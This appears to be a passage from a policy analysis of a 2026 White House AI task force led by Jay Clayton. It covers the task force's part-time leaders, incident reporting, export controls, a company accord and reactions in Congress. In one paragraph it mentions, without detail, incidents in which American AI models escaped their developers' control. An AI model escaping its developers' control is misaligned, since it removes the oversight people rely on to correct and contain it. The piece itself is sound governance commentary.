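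This episode is the best argument for a central body. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, so he could have told Lutnick what the NSA would lose. But nothing in the reported charter would have made Lutnick wait to hear from him. The Commerce Department holds the strongest power that any official used over an AI model in 2026, yet none of the force's four leaders comes from that department.

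If the hypothetical company whose model can guide a novice in making a pathogen called Washington instead of London, Michael would be the obvious person to contact, because he leads the work on receiving such reports. He could bring in the health department, which is a member of the force. This is better than having four ministries argue over who is responsible. But if the company refused to secure the model, Michael would have to persuade Lutnick or Ferguson to act, and export controls are poorly suited to stopping a thief who is already in the United States.

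### Leaders who keep their other jobs

The case for part-time leaders is that they have powers a White House adviser lacks. Ferguson runs an agency that can investigate a company, and Kupor's office was already recruiting cyber security specialists under the June order. The arrangement was also quick to set up, with the first meeting 11 days after the announcement.

The obvious drawback is that Clayton has limited time, especially now that he is also acting national cyber director. The force had put him and Cairncross jointly in charge of its working group on the accord, so he now holds both of the jobs the work was supposed to be split between. Deputies can do much of it for him, but outsiders don't know who they are.

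Ferguson's powers may also discourage companies from reporting their mistakes. If a company tells the force about a break-in, Ferguson can open a case against the company. American aviation dealt with the same problem in the 1970s by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect confidential safety reports. The force could do the same by keeping Michael's reporting system separate from Ferguson's committee, although companies would then expect some protection in return for reporting.

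Part-time leaders are a sensible choice for a four-month review. If Wiles makes the force permanent, it will need a full-time leader.

### An intelligence chief in charge

Much of the evidence about dangerous models is classified, including the NSA's tests and most of what the government knows about foreign attempts to steal or misuse American models. Clayton can see all of it and take it to the president. Congress created his main job after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to make agencies share what they knew, and AI policy has a similar problem with sharing information.

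His background is more relevant to the task than his title. According to ODNI, his own office, he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes companies disclose their risks to investors. He has cited that commission and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk. Both have legal powers over the companies they supervise, so the comparison is a reason to have a stronger body than the one he runs.

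The main objection is that most of the work is not intelligence work. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that Clayton now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. He also has to report on threats to civil liberties, some of which could come from intelligence agencies using AI to watch people, and he would find it hard to criticise those agencies freely.

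Secrecy could also spread to matters that the public needs to know about, because an intelligence chief is used to keeping documents such as the voluntary framework closed. Critics had complained about the framework's secrecy before the force existed. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group: "If only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work."

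Clayton also took over a weakened office, which has fewer people to lend to the force. Bill Pulte, then the office's acting head, sent dozens of borrowed staff back to their home agencies in June. The Bulwark's writer, who helped draft the law that created the office, accepts that it had grown bloated but thinks Pulte made the cuts for the wrong reasons.

### Staying ahead and assessing the risk

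Clayton sees no conflict between leading the world in AI and protecting Americans from it. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Journal*, because falling behind would make America's adversaries more dangerous. If China built the most capable models first, American officials would have less influence over how anyone used them. A body that considered only the risks of AI might also recommend stopping everything, so somebody has to weigh them against the benefits.

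But this argument depends on American models being less dangerous than foreign ones. In the incidents that led to the accord, the models that escaped their developers' control were American. Extending the American lead faster does not reduce that danger, and could increase it if companies have less time for testing.

The United States has combined the two jobs before. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted commercial nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it went easy on the industry it was trying to build, and in 1974 Congress split it and gave safety to a separate regulator. The stakes are lower for the force because it is only writing a report, but its members could also feel pressure to go easy on the AI industry.

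WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), a CNN report, notes that Trump puts outpacing China ahead of public concern about AI and once called the fears a "hoax". Bessent, a member of the force, has called warnings of existential risk alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. An official who concluded that American companies should slow down would have to say so to people who have publicly rejected that view. A separate team could write the risk assessment and publish it before the force decided what to recommend. The science council might have filled that role if someone other than Sacks were leading the study.

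### The first two months

At its first meeting, the force set up three committees. Michael leads the committee on incident reports, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports, citing a White House account, that nobody discussed new laws or rules.

The Justice Department had set up its own task force two days earlier. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes it as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The task force will coordinate cases against foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, and prosecutors must report such cases to it on request. The department also plans to press AI companies to keep internal safeguards, which is more relevant to the risk of models acting in harmful ways without criminal misuse.

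The most concrete result came on 3 December, when the six companies behind the accord agreed to the five deadlines for carrying it out. They did so at a meeting with officials who included, according to Stan, the three vice chairs and Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. The force deserves some credit, though the companies may have picked dates they expected to meet anyway.

The officials and companies also discussed recent AI discoveries about weaknesses in encryption. According to CNA, the White House said afterwards that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A central body is useful here because it can give the public one answer instead of several. The statement would be more convincing if the government had published the assessment behind it.

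The reporting system is less advanced. The White House does not seem to have announced a deadline or a standard form for reporting incidents. A company in the United States could therefore take months to report a break-in, as OpenAI did in the case Australia complained about, without breaking any of the force's rules.

### Reactions in Congress and outside

Several influential Republican senators did not know about the force before Trump announced it, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. Technology companies told Politico that they were surprised too. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said that the force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity.

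Trahan is right that nothing protects the force from the White House changing its mind. The administration could reply that it set up the force in days, while Congress has spent years failing to pass a law. Congress has some hold over the force's four leaders, because committees can question them about their main jobs. For example, Clayton would find it hard to refuse a question about AI at an intelligence hearing.

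Outside experts seem to have written little about the force itself. Their criticism mostly concerns the informal system it inherited. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants the government to be able to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosures, a right to go to court and perhaps a way for Congress to reverse the decision. Lutnick's export controls show why both the power and the conditions on it matter. He was able to act quickly, but his action also took a useful tool away from the NSA.

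Crowell & Moring notes that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. Trump would find it harder to oppose the bill if the force recommended something similar, but he would have a new reason to oppose it if the force warned mainly about overregulation.

### Waiting for the report

Trump and Wiles will receive the report, but it is not clear that anyone else will. The British institute's letter had much of its effect because MPs could read it on the day the prime minister quoted it. Americans may learn only what the White House chooses to release from the US report.

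The companies' last deadlines fall on 31 January, just before the force's report is due, so the report could list which companies have hired an auditor and which have not. Nobody has said that it will. It is also too early to tell whether Wiles will extend the force, give its work to a permanent agency or let it lapse. If it ends in February, it cannot answer for any later disaster.

| Question | Sacks's post | Super Intelligence Force |
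|---|---|---|
| Who is named? | One adviser, who also covered cryptocurrency | Clayton as chair, with three vice chairs |
| To whom do they report? | The president, in practice | The president and the chief of staff |
| What can they stop? | Nothing formally, though an order fell after he objected | Nothing as a group; Ferguson's agency can take a company to court |
| Who can remove them? | The president | The president; the chief of staff decides whether the force continues |
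| What happens if they fail? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty, though the president could dismiss them from their main jobs |
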